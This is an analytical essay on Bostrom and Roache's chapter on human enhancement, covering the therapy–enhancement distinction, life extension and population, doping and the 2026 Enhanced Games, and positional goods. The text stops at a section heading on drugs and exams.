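# Nick Bostrom and Rebecca Roache's "Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement"

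## The chapter, its argument about therapy and enhancement, and its later use

Human enhancement is the use of drugs, surgery, genetic techniques or other means to improve people beyond ordinary good health. Ethicists have argued about it for decades, over doping in sport, stimulants in universities and the prospect of parents choosing their children's genes. "Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement", by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Rebecca Roache, surveys those arguments and makes a case for enhancement. It appears on pages 120 to 152 of *New Waves in Applied Ethics*, which Jesper Ryberg, Thomas Petersen and Clark Wolf edited for Palgrave Macmillan. The book's other topics include animals, computers, discrimination and freedom of speech, according to Makerere University's catalogue record. Most citations give the year as 2008, but the book went on sale on 13 November 2007, according to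 The Portobello Bookshop's listing. The same listing gives Bostrom's post as director of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He had already published two defences of enhancement, in 2003 and 2005.

In *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* (2008), Bostrom and Roache first ask whether there is a usable distinction between therapy and enhancement. They then discuss one or two disputes in each of five areas (lifespan, physical capacity, mood and personality, cognition, and the selection of children's traits) and end without a general conclusion.

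Bostrom and Roache use "therapy" for interventions that aim to cure or repair a specific disease or injury, and "enhancement" for those that aim to improve a person beyond the normal healthy state. Bioconservatives hold that therapy is permissible, or worth supporting, or a proper use of public money, and that enhancement is not. Transhumanists hold that people should develop and offer enhancements for the same reasons as medical treatments. Bostrom and Roache place the whole burden of distinguishing therapy from enhancement on bioconservatives, since transhumanists would treat both alike.

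### Six objections to the line

Bostrom and Roache point out that doctors already do much besides cure, including palliative care, obstetrics, contraception, fertility treatment and cosmetic dentistry. They add that plenty of enhancement happens outside clinics, as when office workers drink coffee or people meditate to lift their mood. This is probably the weakest of their six objections. The examples show that "therapy" and "what doctors do" are different categories, but a bioconservative can accept that and still argue that doctors ought to do less. However, few people who argue this would want to explain what is wrong with contraception, as they would have to.

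Vaccination is harder to classify because it doesn't cure anyone. It can be called preventive therapy or an enhancement of the immune system, and Bostrom and Roache see little reason to prefer either description (they say the same of slowing the ageing process). In *Limits to human enhancement*, the medical ethicist Bjørn Hofmann (2017) reports that Coenen and co-workers tried to solve the problem by grouping prevention and restoration together as non-enhancing. They separated these from treatments that leave patients better than they were before they fell ill and from interventions on healthy people. This works if the classification depends on an intervention's purpose. Eric Juengst and Daniel Moseley describe an account of this sort in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015). On that account, a genetic "vaccine" against predictable muscle damage counts as treatment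 even if it leaves the muscle tougher than normal. The drawback is that the classification then depends on what counts as a disease, and the health professions have always found it easy to define new ones.

The most worked-out objection concerns the word "normal". Many human capacities follow a bell curve, with most people near the middle and fewer towards either end. Someone who defines abnormality as two standard deviations below the average (a standard deviation being the usual measure of spread) has picked a point on a smooth slope, and Bostrom and Roache see no medical or moral fact that makes the point special. They then compare two people. A woman who started two standard deviations above the average in cognitive capacity has a neurological disease that costs her one of them, so she remains above average; curing her is therapy. Somebody else has no disease and sits two below; raising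 that person to one below is enhancement. On the usual IQ scale, where the average is 100 and a standard deviation is 15 points, the cases look like this:

| | Before | After | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifted woman with a disease | 115 (84th percentile) | 130 (98th percentile) | Therapy |
| Person with low capacity and no disease | 70 (2nd percentile) | 85 (16th percentile) | Enhancement |

Both gain 15 points, but the enhanced person still ends up 30 points below where the sick woman was before treatment. A funder who supports only therapy will help her back into the top few per cent and leave the other person near the bottom.

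The second person in the example should start at one and a half standard deviations below the average. Clinicians conventionally put the threshold for intellectual disability at roughly two, so a bioconservative could otherwise say that this person has a disability and count the case as therapy. The change doesn't affect the puzzle.

A bioconservative might also say that the woman has lost something and the other person has not. That difference is real, but it depends on comparing her with her own earlier level. If she is compared with the range typical of the species, she may have no claim to treatment, because her disease has only brought her down into the normal range, as Juengst and Moseley observe of the naturally gifted. Hardly anyone would turn her away for that reason. So the bioconservative has to use personal baselines, and then the person with low capacity has no claim to treatment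 because he never had more to lose. Bostrom and Roache add that there may be no fact of the matter about which low scores are pathological. If a gene that one person in five carries is associated with slightly lower intelligence, is it a disease? A person with many such genes could have a serious impairment without any distinctive disease process.

In *Treating the Enhancement Debate*, Joseph Roberts (2014) finds a further problem in reading "normal" as the statistical average. If five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on some capacity, the average is 3. Raising the two lowest scores to 3 lifts the average to 3.6, which puts three people below normal, and treating them raises the average again. On this definition, therapy isn't finished until everyone matches the highest scorer. A fixed benchmark would avoid this, but someone would have to choose it.

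Capacities also change over a lifetime. If a treatment gives an 80-year-old the stamina, eyesight and reaction time of his twenties, Bostrom and Roache think it is equally natural to call it "therapy" or "enhancement". Roberts raises a similar problem with a 90-year-old whose liver is failing, asking whether doctors who have begun to repair it should stop once it works as well as a typical 90-year-old's. An account based on normal functioning compares people with others of similar age and gender, so it classes the 80-year-old's treatment as enhancement. But that answer depends on the decision to compare old people only with other old people, which needs its own defence.

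The chapter next considers poor eyesight. Laser surgery treats it, and perhaps contact lenses and glasses do too. Software that enlarges the text on a screen and an assistant who handles the paperwork are harder to classify. If all of these count as enhancements, "enhancement" becomes another word for technology. Counting only changes inside the body would require explaining where the inside begins and why it matters morally. Juengst and Moseley stipulate that the term covers only biomedical interventions, though they admit that caffeine blurs the boundary. Roberts accepts that boundary as clear but denies that it has any moral weight. He notes that learning to read changes how the brain processes information and that dairy farming spread the genes that let adults digest milk, so inventions outside medicine also alter human biology.

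Finally, even a precise line between therapy and enhancement would not show that enhancement deserves different moral treatment. If a cure and an enhancement raise the same capacity by the same amount, bioconservatives still need to explain why the difference between them matters. Most of the other objections concern definition, and a better definition might answer them, but it would not provide this explanation.

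### The case for keeping it

Juengst and Moseley offer a logical point in defence of the line between therapy and enhancement, which they credit to the philosopher Allen Buchanan. Surgery that strengthens a cyclist's ankle is treatment when the ankle is injured and may be enhancement when the cyclist only wants an edge. Using the same operation for both purposes does not make the purposes the same, or show that they deserve the same response. This answers the common argument that there is no distinction because the same drug can serve both purposes, but Bostrom and Roache mostly do not argue that way. Buchanan's point does not help with their vaccine example, which fits both labels in a single use, or with their bell-curve cases, where the labels are clear but have odd implications.

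Norman Daniels, a philosopher of health care, defines the line between therapy and enhancement more fully. In a 2000 paper that Roberts quotes, Daniels distinguishes interventions meant to prevent or cure what we view as diseases or disabilities from those that improve what we view as a normal function of our species. Roberts treats vaccination as a counterexample, which seems too quick, since Daniels explicitly includes prevention. Vaccination is a problem for the definition because it fits both categories. Juengst and Moseley explain that the approach has the advantage of giving health care one fairly unified goal. Doctors can use physiology to judge when a patient has reached the range typical of the species, and her clinical history to judge when she is back at her own level. Daniels's wider theory of justice gives one reason to pursue this goal, which is that disease shuts people out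 of lives that would otherwise be open to them.

Daniels also raised a case that tests his own view. Two children are both expected to reach an adult height of 160 centimetres. One lacks growth hormone and the other is genetically short, and only the child with the deficiency qualifies for the hormone. The case repeats the bell-curve puzzle with a real drug. A defender of normal functioning can say that one child has a malfunction that a doctor can find and correct, and that a health service has to limit what it covers. That is a reasonable view of what a health service owes people, but it does not show that giving the hormone to the other child would be wrong.

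Erik Malmqvist, whose argument Hofmann summarises, addresses the moral question directly. He argues that disease hinders almost any life a person might want, so removing it is more basic than expanding what healthy people can do. We can also specify what it takes to avoid Tay-Sachs disease or cystic fibrosis far more exactly than what it takes to raise intelligence, and the sick tend to have the more urgent claim in distributive justice. Malmqvist concedes that these points do not establish a firm line. They are tendencies, and the woman with an IQ of 115 is an exception to the one about urgency, but an exception does not refute a tendency. Bostrom and Roache do not consider a defence this modest.

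### Insurance and public money

The distinction between therapy and enhancement may be useful to an insurer even if it describes only a tendency. Ana Iltis and her co-authors separate several uses of the distinction in a review that Cherry and Fan (2026) quote at length in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*. Some writers want it to sort permissible interventions from impermissible ones. Others use it to separate what health professionals must provide from what they may provide, or to decide which services third-party payers should cover. The distinction can fail badly as a test of permissibility and still be adequate for a coverage policy, just as states set a minimum voting age even though there is no sharp boundary between childhood and adulthood.

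Pressure to widen the category of therapy is a bigger worry than its unclear boundary with enhancement. Juengst and Moseley report that cosmetic surgeons present their work as relief for diagnosable psychological suffering, and insurers require the diagnosis before they pay. Bostrom and Roache make a similar complaint about drug licensing. When payment depends on a diagnosis, people have a strong reason to obtain one, and the category that was supposed to hold costs down starts to expand.

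Critics from disability studies ask whether a strict rule of restoring only normal function would require designers to make powered wheelchairs slow down and stop at the distance where a walker would tire. No sensible funder would insist on that. The example suggests that "restore normal function" is a workable rough guide to who should get help first but a bad limit on how much help to give. A public scheme could therefore start from diagnosed disease and allow appeals based on need, which would let in the person at the bottom of the bell curve. Bostrom and Roache could accept most of that, because need, rather than the label, would decide the hard cases.

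### Who counts as a bioconservative

The definition of "bioconservative" causes trouble because it joins its conditions with "or". It covers people who think enhancement is wrong in itself as well as people who don't object to enhancement and only want the public budget spent on the sick. For example, it covers both Leon Kass, the chapter's most frequent opponent, who worries that enhancement is dehumanising, and a health economist who has no such worry but would leave growth hormone for healthy children to private buyers.

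Hofmann, following earlier writers, uses finer categories. A "prohibitive" camp appeals to sanctity, dignity or the idea of playing God. A "restrictive" camp has no objection in principle but wants limits for the sake of justice and safety. People in the restrictive camp often do not need to distinguish therapy from enhancement. The complaint that an expensive technology will widen the gap between rich and poor also applies to an expensive cure, so none of the six objections affects it. Bostrom and Roache discuss unequal access and arms races later, under sport and cognition, but they have no name for people who raise these concerns without sharing Kass's.

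Other limits also fit the scheme poorly. Li and Li, writing from a Confucian standpoint in the journal issue that Cherry and Fan introduce, would allow genetic changes that strengthen intelligence or emotional connection but reject ones that gave people wings or fur. They distinguish between developing human nature and replacing it, which permits a good deal of enhancement.

Roache later took a more sympathetic interest in opponents of enhancement. In *Enhancing Conservatism*, Roache and Savulescu (2016) wrote that bioliberals, who take a permissive view of enhancement, often dismiss conservative values and so understand bioconservatives poorly. Roache and Savulescu set out to improve that understanding. Their complaint concerns conservative values, not justice, so it bears more on how the two sides argue than on the definition.

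### Whether transhumanists need a definition too

Bostrom and Roache say that the difficulty of defining the distinction between therapy and enhancement is a problem only for people whose arguments depend on it. This is strictly right, but a transhumanist who wants to develop and offer enhancements still has to know which changes are improvements, and later critics have challenged transhumanists on this point.

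Earp, Sandberg and colleagues (2014), in *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?*, cite the chapter as an example of the "functional-augmentative" approach, their term for the view that an intervention is an enhancement if it makes some capacity do more of what it normally does. They object that more is not always better. A soldier might benefit from a drug that dulls the emotional force of wartime memories, and musicians take beta blockers to reduce an ordinary stress reaction before a concert. Under their own "welfarist" definition, an enhancement is any change in a person's biology or psychology that raises the chances of a good life in the circumstances, whether or not anyone calls it therapy.

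Earp and colleagues are allies of Bostrom and Roache, and their criticism is only partly fair. They quote the chapter's opening and its list of bodily capacities, which do describe enhancement as boosting things. Elsewhere Bostrom and Roache ask at some length what would count as an improvement in mood or personality, and they admit the answer is often unclear.

Hofmann is less sympathetic. He thinks well-being is about as broad and contestable as health, so defining enhancement by well-being replaces one vague concept with another. He thinks advocates who demand precision about "disease" and "therapy" should be as precise about "better", and say what will improve and on what evidence. He finds no decisive argument on either side of the therapy-enhancement dispute. His demand for precision seems right, and it reduces the advantage that Bostrom and Roache claim for transhumanists. It also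 strengthens Malmqvist's remark that one can specify the absence of a disease more exactly than the presence of a better mind.

The dispute remains unresolved. Iltis and her co-authors reviewed the literature on moral enhancement, which aims to make people behave better, and found that writers still disagree on basic terms. Some measure enhancement from a normal human baseline and others from the individual's own, the same choice as in the bell-curve example. In September 2026, Cherry and Fan described the literature as far from any sort of consensus.

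### Citations and course lists

Later authors have drawn on the chapter mostly for its cases. Roberts reuses its gifted patient as the problem of "the genius" and adds a sprinter called Barry, who is still a superb athlete after pulling a hamstring. Repairing the hamstring is treatment, yet it restores him to a level far above normal. Roberts concludes that ethicists should drop the distinction between therapy and enhancement and ask directly about well-being, rights over one's body and distributive justice. His argument doesn't fully support this conclusion, because he assumes that anyone who gives the distinction moral significance must call it impermissible to enhance a below-average person. One could instead hold only that nobody is obliged to provide the enhancement. Hofmann quotes the chapter's list of non-curative medicine and cites its vaccination example, treating the chapter as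 a standard statement of the case against the distinction.

Articles devoted to critiquing the chapter are hard to find, as are reviews of the book. Palgrave Macmillan's page for *New Waves in Applied Ethics* includes praise from the philosophers Roger Crisp and Torbjörn Tännsjö, but these are publisher's endorsements of the whole collection.

Its use in teaching is harder still to document. Of four published reading lists on the ethics of enhancement, none includes it:

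- At Toronto Metropolitan University, Schwartz, in *ARE*, a reading course pitched at the level of a graduate seminar, assigns two other papers by Bostrom, "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" and "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant". One week deals entirely with the treatment-enhancement distinction, and its readings are by Resnik, Daniels, Amundson and Holtug.
- Racine (2016), in her *Syllabus* for a one-credit graduate course at Arizona State University, assigns Bostrom's "Transhumanist Values" and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry.
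- Racine, Ellison and Herkert (2016), in *Human Enhancement Bibliography*, an annotated guide to the subject, list Bostrom's 2009 paper on cognitive enhancement with Anders Sandberg and the essay collection he edited with Julian Savulescu.
- The Online Ethics Center's *Readings* for a course on genomics, ethics and society rely on Michael Sandel, on Garcia and Sandler, and on S. Matthew Liao, with nothing by Bostrom.

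Four lists are weak evidence, especially since three come from the Online Ethics Center's collection and Racine contributed to two. They suggest that instructors who teach Bostrom's work on enhancement have tended to choose something else he wrote, but they cannot show that nobody teaches the chapter.

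## Extending the human lifespan

Bostrom and Roache start with lifespan. They put life expectancy at birth at roughly 20 to 34 years in the Stone Age and 81 in Japan in 2006, and they credit sanitation, medicine, education and nutrition for the difference. They see little reason to object to extending healthy life further and strong reason to speed it up. Their conclusion depends on the claims that slowing ageing would do far more than ordinary medicine can, and that much longer lives would be good for the people living them and bearable for everyone else.

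### The trend since the chapter appeared

The demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found that life expectancy in the world's longest-lived country had risen by about 2.5 years per decade for 150 years. Bostrom and Roache cite this finding and note that if the trend continued, record life expectancy for women would reach 100 in six decades. Vaupel gave the same projection in *In Methuselah's Mould*, an article on ageing research, and added that the figure would not be 500.

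Progress has slowed since then. S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher in Chicago, and his colleagues studied life expectancy between 1990 and 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight longest-lived countries. Gains slowed in almost all of them, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Even in Hong Kong, which has the world's longest-lived population, the team expects only 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100.

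Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) report slightly more encouraging results in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, which covers 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Average yearly gains in life expectancy held steady at about 100 days for men and 72 for women until the mid-2000s, then fell to 55 and 35. Gains were steadier in the leading regions, which Bonnet and colleagues take as a sign that lifespans can still grow. But in the 2010s women in the record-holding regions gained only about 48 days a year, compared with 91 under the old trend of 2.5 years per decade. At 48 days a year, raising life expectancy from 85 to 100 would take about 114 years instead of 60. The comparison is rough, because Oeppen and Vaupel tracked the world record, not a European one.

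All these figures are for period life expectancy, which combines the death rates at every age in a single calendar year. Cohort life expectancy is the average lifespan of people born in a given year. In the best-performing countries, it rose by 0.46 years with each birth year between 1900 and 1938, and at that pace people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) applies six forecasting methods to people born from 1939 to 2000 in 23 rich countries. The forecast gain is 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, depending on the method, and no cohort in the study is forecast to reach an average of 100.

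Such forecasts could be too pessimistic. Andrade and colleagues checked five of the methods against people born from 1919 to 1938 and found that some underestimated how long these people lived. For the best-performing countries, though, the errors were smaller than the slowdown the same methods now forecast. More than half of that slowdown comes from smaller improvements in survival before the age of five, which demographers have already observed. So few young children now die in rich countries that preventing these deaths would add little to average lifespan.

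None of this proves a biological limit. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* reports slower gains after 2011 in every country studied except Norway, along with slower progress against cardiovascular disease and cancer and a steady rise in body mass index. Ordinary public health measures could presumably restore some of the lost progress. Still, the projected life expectancy of 100 in six decades now looks unlikely. If the projection fails, that would not weaken the chapter's main argument, since Olshansky's team also concludes that radical life extension is implausible unless new technologies address ageing itself.

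### Why ageing and not single diseases

Bostrom and Roache argue that curing particular diseases has only a limited effect on life expectancy in a population that already lives a long time. They estimate that curing all heart disease would add about 7 years to American life expectancy, curing all cancer about 3, and curing both perhaps 8 or 9. The 7-year figure seems to cover stroke as well as heart disease. The CDC's *Heart Disease and Stroke Prevention* (2009) gives nearly 7 years for eliminating all major cardiovascular disease, which includes stroke. Bostrom and Roache count stroke separately, naming it among the things that would kill people saved from heart disease and cancer.

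The combined figure is also mistaken. Suppose a man would die of heart disease at 75, of cancer at 78 if he didn't have heart disease, and of something else at 85 if he had neither. Curing heart disease gives him 3 years and curing cancer gives him none, but curing both gives him 10. Each cure adds more years when the other is available, because it protects people whom the other has saved.

Demographers' standard model of competing risks gives the same result for a whole population. Let A, B and R be the chances of escaping heart disease, cancer and all other causes of death up to a given age. If the causes are independent, the chance of surviving to that age is A × B × R, and the sum of these chances over all ages is life expectancy. The gain from curing both diseases equals the two separate gains plus the sum over all ages of R × (1 − A) × (1 − B), which can't be negative. So if the separate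 gains are 7 and 3 years, the combined gain is at least 10. It could be smaller only if curing one disease caused earlier deaths from another.

The main point still holds because 10 or 12 years is not very much. As a rule of thumb, an adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years. Cures that prevented half of all deaths at every age would therefore give an adult the risk of someone eight years younger, and eight years later the risk would be as high as before. To add 80 years this way, medicine would have to prevent all but about one in a thousand of the deaths that now occur at each age. Olshansky compares the problem to a game of Whac-a-Mole in which the moles come up faster the longer one plays.

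### A thousand years

Bostrom and Roache write that without ageing, the yearly risk of death might stay where it is in the late teens or early twenties, and life expectancy would be around 1,000 years. They don't show their calculation, but if the risk is the same every year, the average lifespan is 1 divided by that risk, so a risk of 1 in 1,000 gives 1,000 years. The median is lower, at about 693 years, because a minority of very long lives pulls up the average. About 90 per cent of people would reach 100, 37 per cent would reach 1,000 and 5 per cent would reach 3,000.

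How long people would live if they did not age depends on the risk of death one assumes. Harris (2002), in *Intimations of Immortality*, a lecture on the ethics of life extension, cites an estimate of 1,200 years by the biologist Steven Austad, who assumed that people would go on dying at the rate of 11-year-olds. In rich countries, well below 1 in 1,200 11-year-olds die each year, so his assumption should give a figure several times higher. The risk also would not stay constant for centuries. Harris points out that accidents, wars and infections would still kill people who did not age, and that new diseases and resistant bacteria could make them more vulnerable over time. The figure of 1,000 years is best read as an illustration of how many present-day deaths are due to ageing.

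Nobody has yet shown that a treatment can slow ageing in people. Blagosklonny (2021), a cancer researcher, says in his opinionated paper *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that restricted diets, genetic changes and the drug rapamycin postpone age-related disease and lengthen life in animals, but that doctors have not used such methods in humans. Commenting on his team's results in 2024, Olshansky said that efforts to slow ageing had so far not succeeded. He wants the field to aim at extending healthspan, the years a person lives in good health, rather than lifespan.

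### Williams and the Makropulos case

The best-known philosophical argument against a very long life comes from a 1973 essay by Bernard Williams, named after a play by Karel Čapek. The play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, takes an elixir of life at 42 and stays that age for three centuries. By then everything bores her, so she stops taking the elixir and dies.

Williams accepted that death is normally an evil because it frustrates desires that give people a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. But he argued that in an endless life, a person whose character stayed the same would eventually complete or abandon every such project and have nothing left to live for. She could escape boredom by taking up new projects and becoming a different sort of person, but then it is unclear whether she has survived in any sense she cared about, or whether a series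 of overlapping lives has replaced her own.

Bostrom and Roache first reply that we should not forbid a life because its worth is doubtful. Many people think a life of computer games or daytime television is not worthwhile, but nobody proposes withholding life-saving medicine from people who live that way. This is a good argument against a ban, but Williams was asking whether endless life is desirable. It also gives little support to the chapter's conclusion that research should be accelerated. Accelerating something is much harder to justify than tolerating it, and here it requires that the extra centuries be good for people.

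Bostrom and Roache's second reply is that people fit their projects to the time they expect to have. Elina spent 42 years expecting an ordinary lifespan, so it isn't surprising that her ambitions ran out. Someone who expected from an early age to live indefinitely could plan to master every instrument in the orchestra, write a book in each major language or travel to Alpha Centauri.

This reply works fairly well for a life of 1,000 years, but less well for the endless one Williams had in mind, since any finite list of finite projects comes to an end. It also leaves out everyone now alive who might benefit, because the first people to use a treatment for ageing would have grown up expecting to live to about 80, just as Elina did. They could make new plans, as people do after a divorce or a late change of career, but then the doubt about whether they remain the same people returns. In *Life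 in Over-abundance*, Bhattacharya and Simpson (2014) describe John Harris's answer that a blind woman who regains her sight may change in some essential respect, but her choice to have the operation is still rational.

Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, defends Williams in a way that avoids the second reply. He grants the critics' point that people might never run out of things to live for. On his reading, Williams needs to claim only that people could conceivably run out, and that anyone who does will have died too late. Longer projects make running out less likely but don't rule it out, so Bostrom and Roache have not answered this version of the argument.

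However, the weaker premise supports only a weaker conclusion. People can outlive their reasons for living by 80 too, yet hardly anyone thinks a healthy 50-year-old therefore has no good reason to want another thirty years. If dying too late is only a possibility, one has to weigh it against dying too early, which is close to certain without the treatment for anyone who still has plans at 90. A person could also stop the treatment, as Elina did. Hauskeller's argument is a good reason to keep that option open, but not a good reason to refuse the treatment.

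Nicholas Agar, another philosopher, thinks that people who did not age would suffer from fear, not boredom. With centuries to lose, they would find even a drive to the cinema too dangerous and would retreat into virtual worlds. Bhattacharya and Simpson object that people do not weigh risks this way, and that even someone who did would not live in constant fear. Suppose the drive carries a one in ten million chance of death. The expected loss is about 2 minutes of life for someone with 40 years left and about 53 minutes for someone with 1,000. The difference might deter some people from seeing a film they cared little about. But the estimate of 1,000 years already assumes that people run the ordinary risks of young adults, so they would not have to hide indoors to live that long.

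### The cost of the old

Critics also worry that the young would have to support a growing number of old people. Bostrom and Roache begin with a parity argument, that the same objection applies to measures nearly everyone accepts. Seat belts, health warnings on cigarettes and the fluorescent jackets of road workers all prolong life, and nobody wants to abolish them to save on pensions. This shows that prolonging life isn't objectionable in itself, but the critics are concerned with scale, and these measures add far less to a life than the centuries that enhancement might add.

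Bostrom and Roache's better reply is that slowing ageing would extend healthspan, so old people could keep working and paying taxes. A final illness would cost no more than it does now, and society could spread that cost over more years. By contrast, Blagosklonny argues that current medicine lengthens the time people spend ill by treating one disease at a time.

Good health makes later retirement possible, but governments would still have to require it. If people work from 20 to 65 and die at 85, they work 2.25 years for each year of retirement. If they lived to 150 and still retired at 65, the ratio would fall to about 0.5. Keeping it at 2.25 would mean retiring at 110. That is reasonable for someone with the body of a 40-year-old, but a government that tried to phase it in would probably meet strong resistance.

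Harris worries more about who would get the treatment. He expects it to be expensive, so mortals and "immortals" would live side by side in rich countries, while poor countries would largely go without. He doesn't think this justifies a ban, since hospitals give kidney transplants to some patients even though they cannot provide them for all.

### Overpopulation

Bostrom and Roache give several reasons to doubt that longer lives would overcrowd the planet. Population growth has slowed, and nearly all remaining growth is in less developed countries, where better education and living standards tend to lower the birth rate. Rich countries, many with shrinking populations, would probably get the technology first. If women could conceive later in life, many might put off having children, which could reduce the number of births each year. They conclude that the net effect on population is far from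 obvious.

A country with a steady million births a year has 80 million people if they live to 80 on average, and its population would level off at a billion if they lived to 1,000. The effect of longer lives on population would therefore depend on how far births fell. The table starts with a generation of 100 people and, for simplicity, leaves out deaths.

| Children per couple | Parents' age at birth | People after 300 years | Eventual total |
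|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 1,100 | No limit |
| 2 | 60 | 600 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 30 | 383 | 400 |
| 1 | 30 | 200 | 200 |

Having children later slows population growth but does not stop it. Growth would stop if couples had fewer than two children on average, even if nobody died, because each generation would be smaller than the last. Many rich countries already have birth rates that low, which supports the chapter's optimism. But people who stayed fertile for centuries might not stop at one or two children. A couple who had a child every 60 years would seem restrained by present standards, yet they would have ten children after 600 years.

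Bostrom and Roache suggest that, as a last resort, people who want radical life extension could agree to limit how often they have children. A limit on the total would work better, since people who have children slowly can still have large families if they live long enough. Bostrom and Roache consider any such policy more humane than withholding the treatment. The nature of the treatment supports their view, since slowing ageing would prevent a great deal of illness as well as lengthen life. *Tragedy and delight*, an essay on the ethics of slowing ageing, presents these two effects as a dilemma because they come together. Harris asks whether anyone could tell patients that they must die at 50 because the only cure would let them live to 300.

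But the limit on children needs a penalty for people who break it. If the penalty is losing the treatment, the state would be withholding life-saving medicine from people because it disapproves of how they live, which Bostrom and Roache condemn in their first reply to Williams. They could answer that having extra children burdens others, unlike watching daytime television, and their principle allows limits on significant harm. Fines or higher taxes would fit that principle better, though only the rich could then afford large families.

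## Sport, cognitive enhancement and fairness

A longer healthy life would be worth having even if everyone had one. This is less obvious for greater speed or strength. Bostrom and Roache approach physical enhancement through doping in sport, where it is least obvious.

### Doping and the purpose of sport

Julian Savulescu, Bennett Foddy and Matthew Clayton defended doping in a 2004 article, *Why We Should Allow Performance Enhancing Drugs in Sport*. The World Anti-Doping Agency bans drugs to keep competition fair and to protect what it calls the spirit of sport. Savulescu and his co-authors answer that competition would also be fair if everyone could take drugs. They also argue that doping is consistent with the spirit of sport. A horse race tests biological potential because the horse has no say in its preparation, but human athletes choose their diet, training and tactics, and choosing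 a drug exercises the same judgement. They conclude that sporting authorities should ban only unsafe drugs.

Bostrom and Roache think this underrates biology. Sports group competitors by sex, age and sometimes weight because how much a feat impresses us depends on what we expect of that kind of body. A crowd would be amazed to see a man run 200 metres in under 19 seconds, but not a cheetah. This doesn't settle the question against drugs, because if a drug improved every athlete's performance by 10 per cent, the best sprinter would still win. But it would then be hard to explain why the drug should be permitted, unless athletes could hide their use so easily that a ban only encouraged cheating.

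Real drugs do not help everyone equally, though. Suppose one sprinter runs 100 metres in 10.00 seconds and another in 10.10, and a drug cuts the first runner's time by 1 per cent and the second's by 3. They now run 9.90 and 9.80, so the sprinter who was slower without the drug wins. Bodies also respond differently to training, so a defender of doping can ask why unequal responses to drugs should matter. The answer depends on what sport is for. People who want to see how fast humans can go by any means should encourage drugs, while those who want sport to test unenhanced bodies should ban them but have to explain why special diets are acceptable. Bostrom and Roache remain agnostic about doping.

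Bostrom and Roache's agnosticism is reasonable, but they could have challenged Savulescu and his co-authors more on enforcement. An athlete who is allowed to take every safe drug can still gain an advantage by adding an unsafe one, so the authorities would have to keep testing.

### The Enhanced Games

Bostrom and Roache mention that a sport could have two versions, one that allows enhancement and one that bans it, but they don't recommend this. Promoters staged something like the first version in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, with competitions in swimming, sprinting and weightlifting. Muller (2026), in *Enhanced Games*, reports the organisers' claim that 38 of the 42 competitors had doped under medical supervision over eight weeks. A win paid $250,000 and a world record another $1 million.

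Only one record was broken, unofficially, when Kristian Gkolomeev of Greece swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds (about a third of one per cent) faster than the official record. Drugs may not explain even that improvement, because the swimmers wore polyurethane suits of a kind banned since 2010, according to Swimming World's *Enhanced Games*.

Front Office Sports' *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (2026) lists 13 personal bests and three winners who said they had taken nothing. If the organisers' count is right, only four competitors had not doped, and three of them won. One of those winners was the sprinter Fred Kerley, but DW notes that he was serving a ban for missed drug tests, which makes his word weaker evidence. He won in 9.97 seconds, much slower than his personal best of 9.76. The women's 100 metres was also slow. Mata (2026) observes in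 *Enhanced Games 2026* that the winner's time would not have qualified her from several heats at the previous year's world championships.

A commentary from Bangor University (2026) correctly concludes that the event did not clearly demonstrate a dramatic advantage for enhanced athletes, but the event did not rule one out either. Nobody assigned the drugs at random, each swimming event had only four competitors, and Kerley is a former world champion who might have beaten the same rivals at any other event. Comparing athletes with their own past results would be fairer, although the suits make that comparison unreliable for swimmers.

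We can learn more from the event about safety standards. Its officials said that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved all the medications. But the FDA approves a drug for particular patients at particular doses, and evidence that testosterone helps men who lack it does not show that it is safe for a healthy sprinter. The parent company also sells many of the substances to the public, so it has a financial interest in making them look safe. The event also did not separate enhanced from unenhanced athletes, and a drug-free version alongside it would still need the drug testing that ordinary sport has now.

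### Positional goods

Elite athletes want drugs mainly to beat other people. Bostrom and Roache therefore classify the benefit as a positional good, one whose value to those who have it depends on others not having it. They don't say where the term comes from, but Roache (2008), in *Enhancement and Cheating*, credits the economist Fred Hirsch and quotes his remark that "if everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better".

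Bostrom and Roache hold that the more positional a good is, the less reason society has to promote it. A tall man may have social advantages, but if everybody grew three inches, nobody would be better off, and they would all have paid for the treatment and run its risks. Health and intelligence also help people compete for jobs and partners, but if everyone became a little healthier or cleverer, there would be less illness and more understanding of the world.

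Suppose two rivals can each enhance themselves at a cost of 3, and if only one does, that person takes 10 from the other. The middle column of the table shows the results if the enhancement has no other effect. In the right-hand column, it also gives each enhanced person an absolute benefit of 5.

| | Purely positional | With an absolute benefit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither enhances | 0 each | 0 each |
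| Only one enhances | +7 and −10 | +12 and −10 |
| Both enhance | −3 each | +2 each |

In the purely positional case, each rival does better by enhancing, getting 7 rather than 0 if the other doesn't enhance and −3 rather than −10 if the other does. So both enhance, and both end up worse off than if neither had. When enhancement also brings an absolute benefit, both still enhance, but they end up better off than if neither had.

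Because the enhancement benefits its user, the spending isn't wasted, but this doesn't make the contest fair. A rival who can't afford to pay 3 still loses 10, however much the enhancement benefits someone who can.

Bostrom and Roache argue that cognitive enhancement has much more non-positional value than physical enhancement. Thinking better helps people solve political problems, make scientific discoveries and appreciate literature, whereas for heavy work, they point out, a forklift is more useful than steroids. They also cite evidence that more intelligent people earn more, have fewer social and economic misfortunes and enjoy better health. The evidence on earnings gives their argument little support, because a high salary is often the reward for beating other candidates. The evidence on health is more relevant, though a correlation between intelligence and health doesn't show that raising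 someone's intelligence would improve their health.

### Drugs and exams

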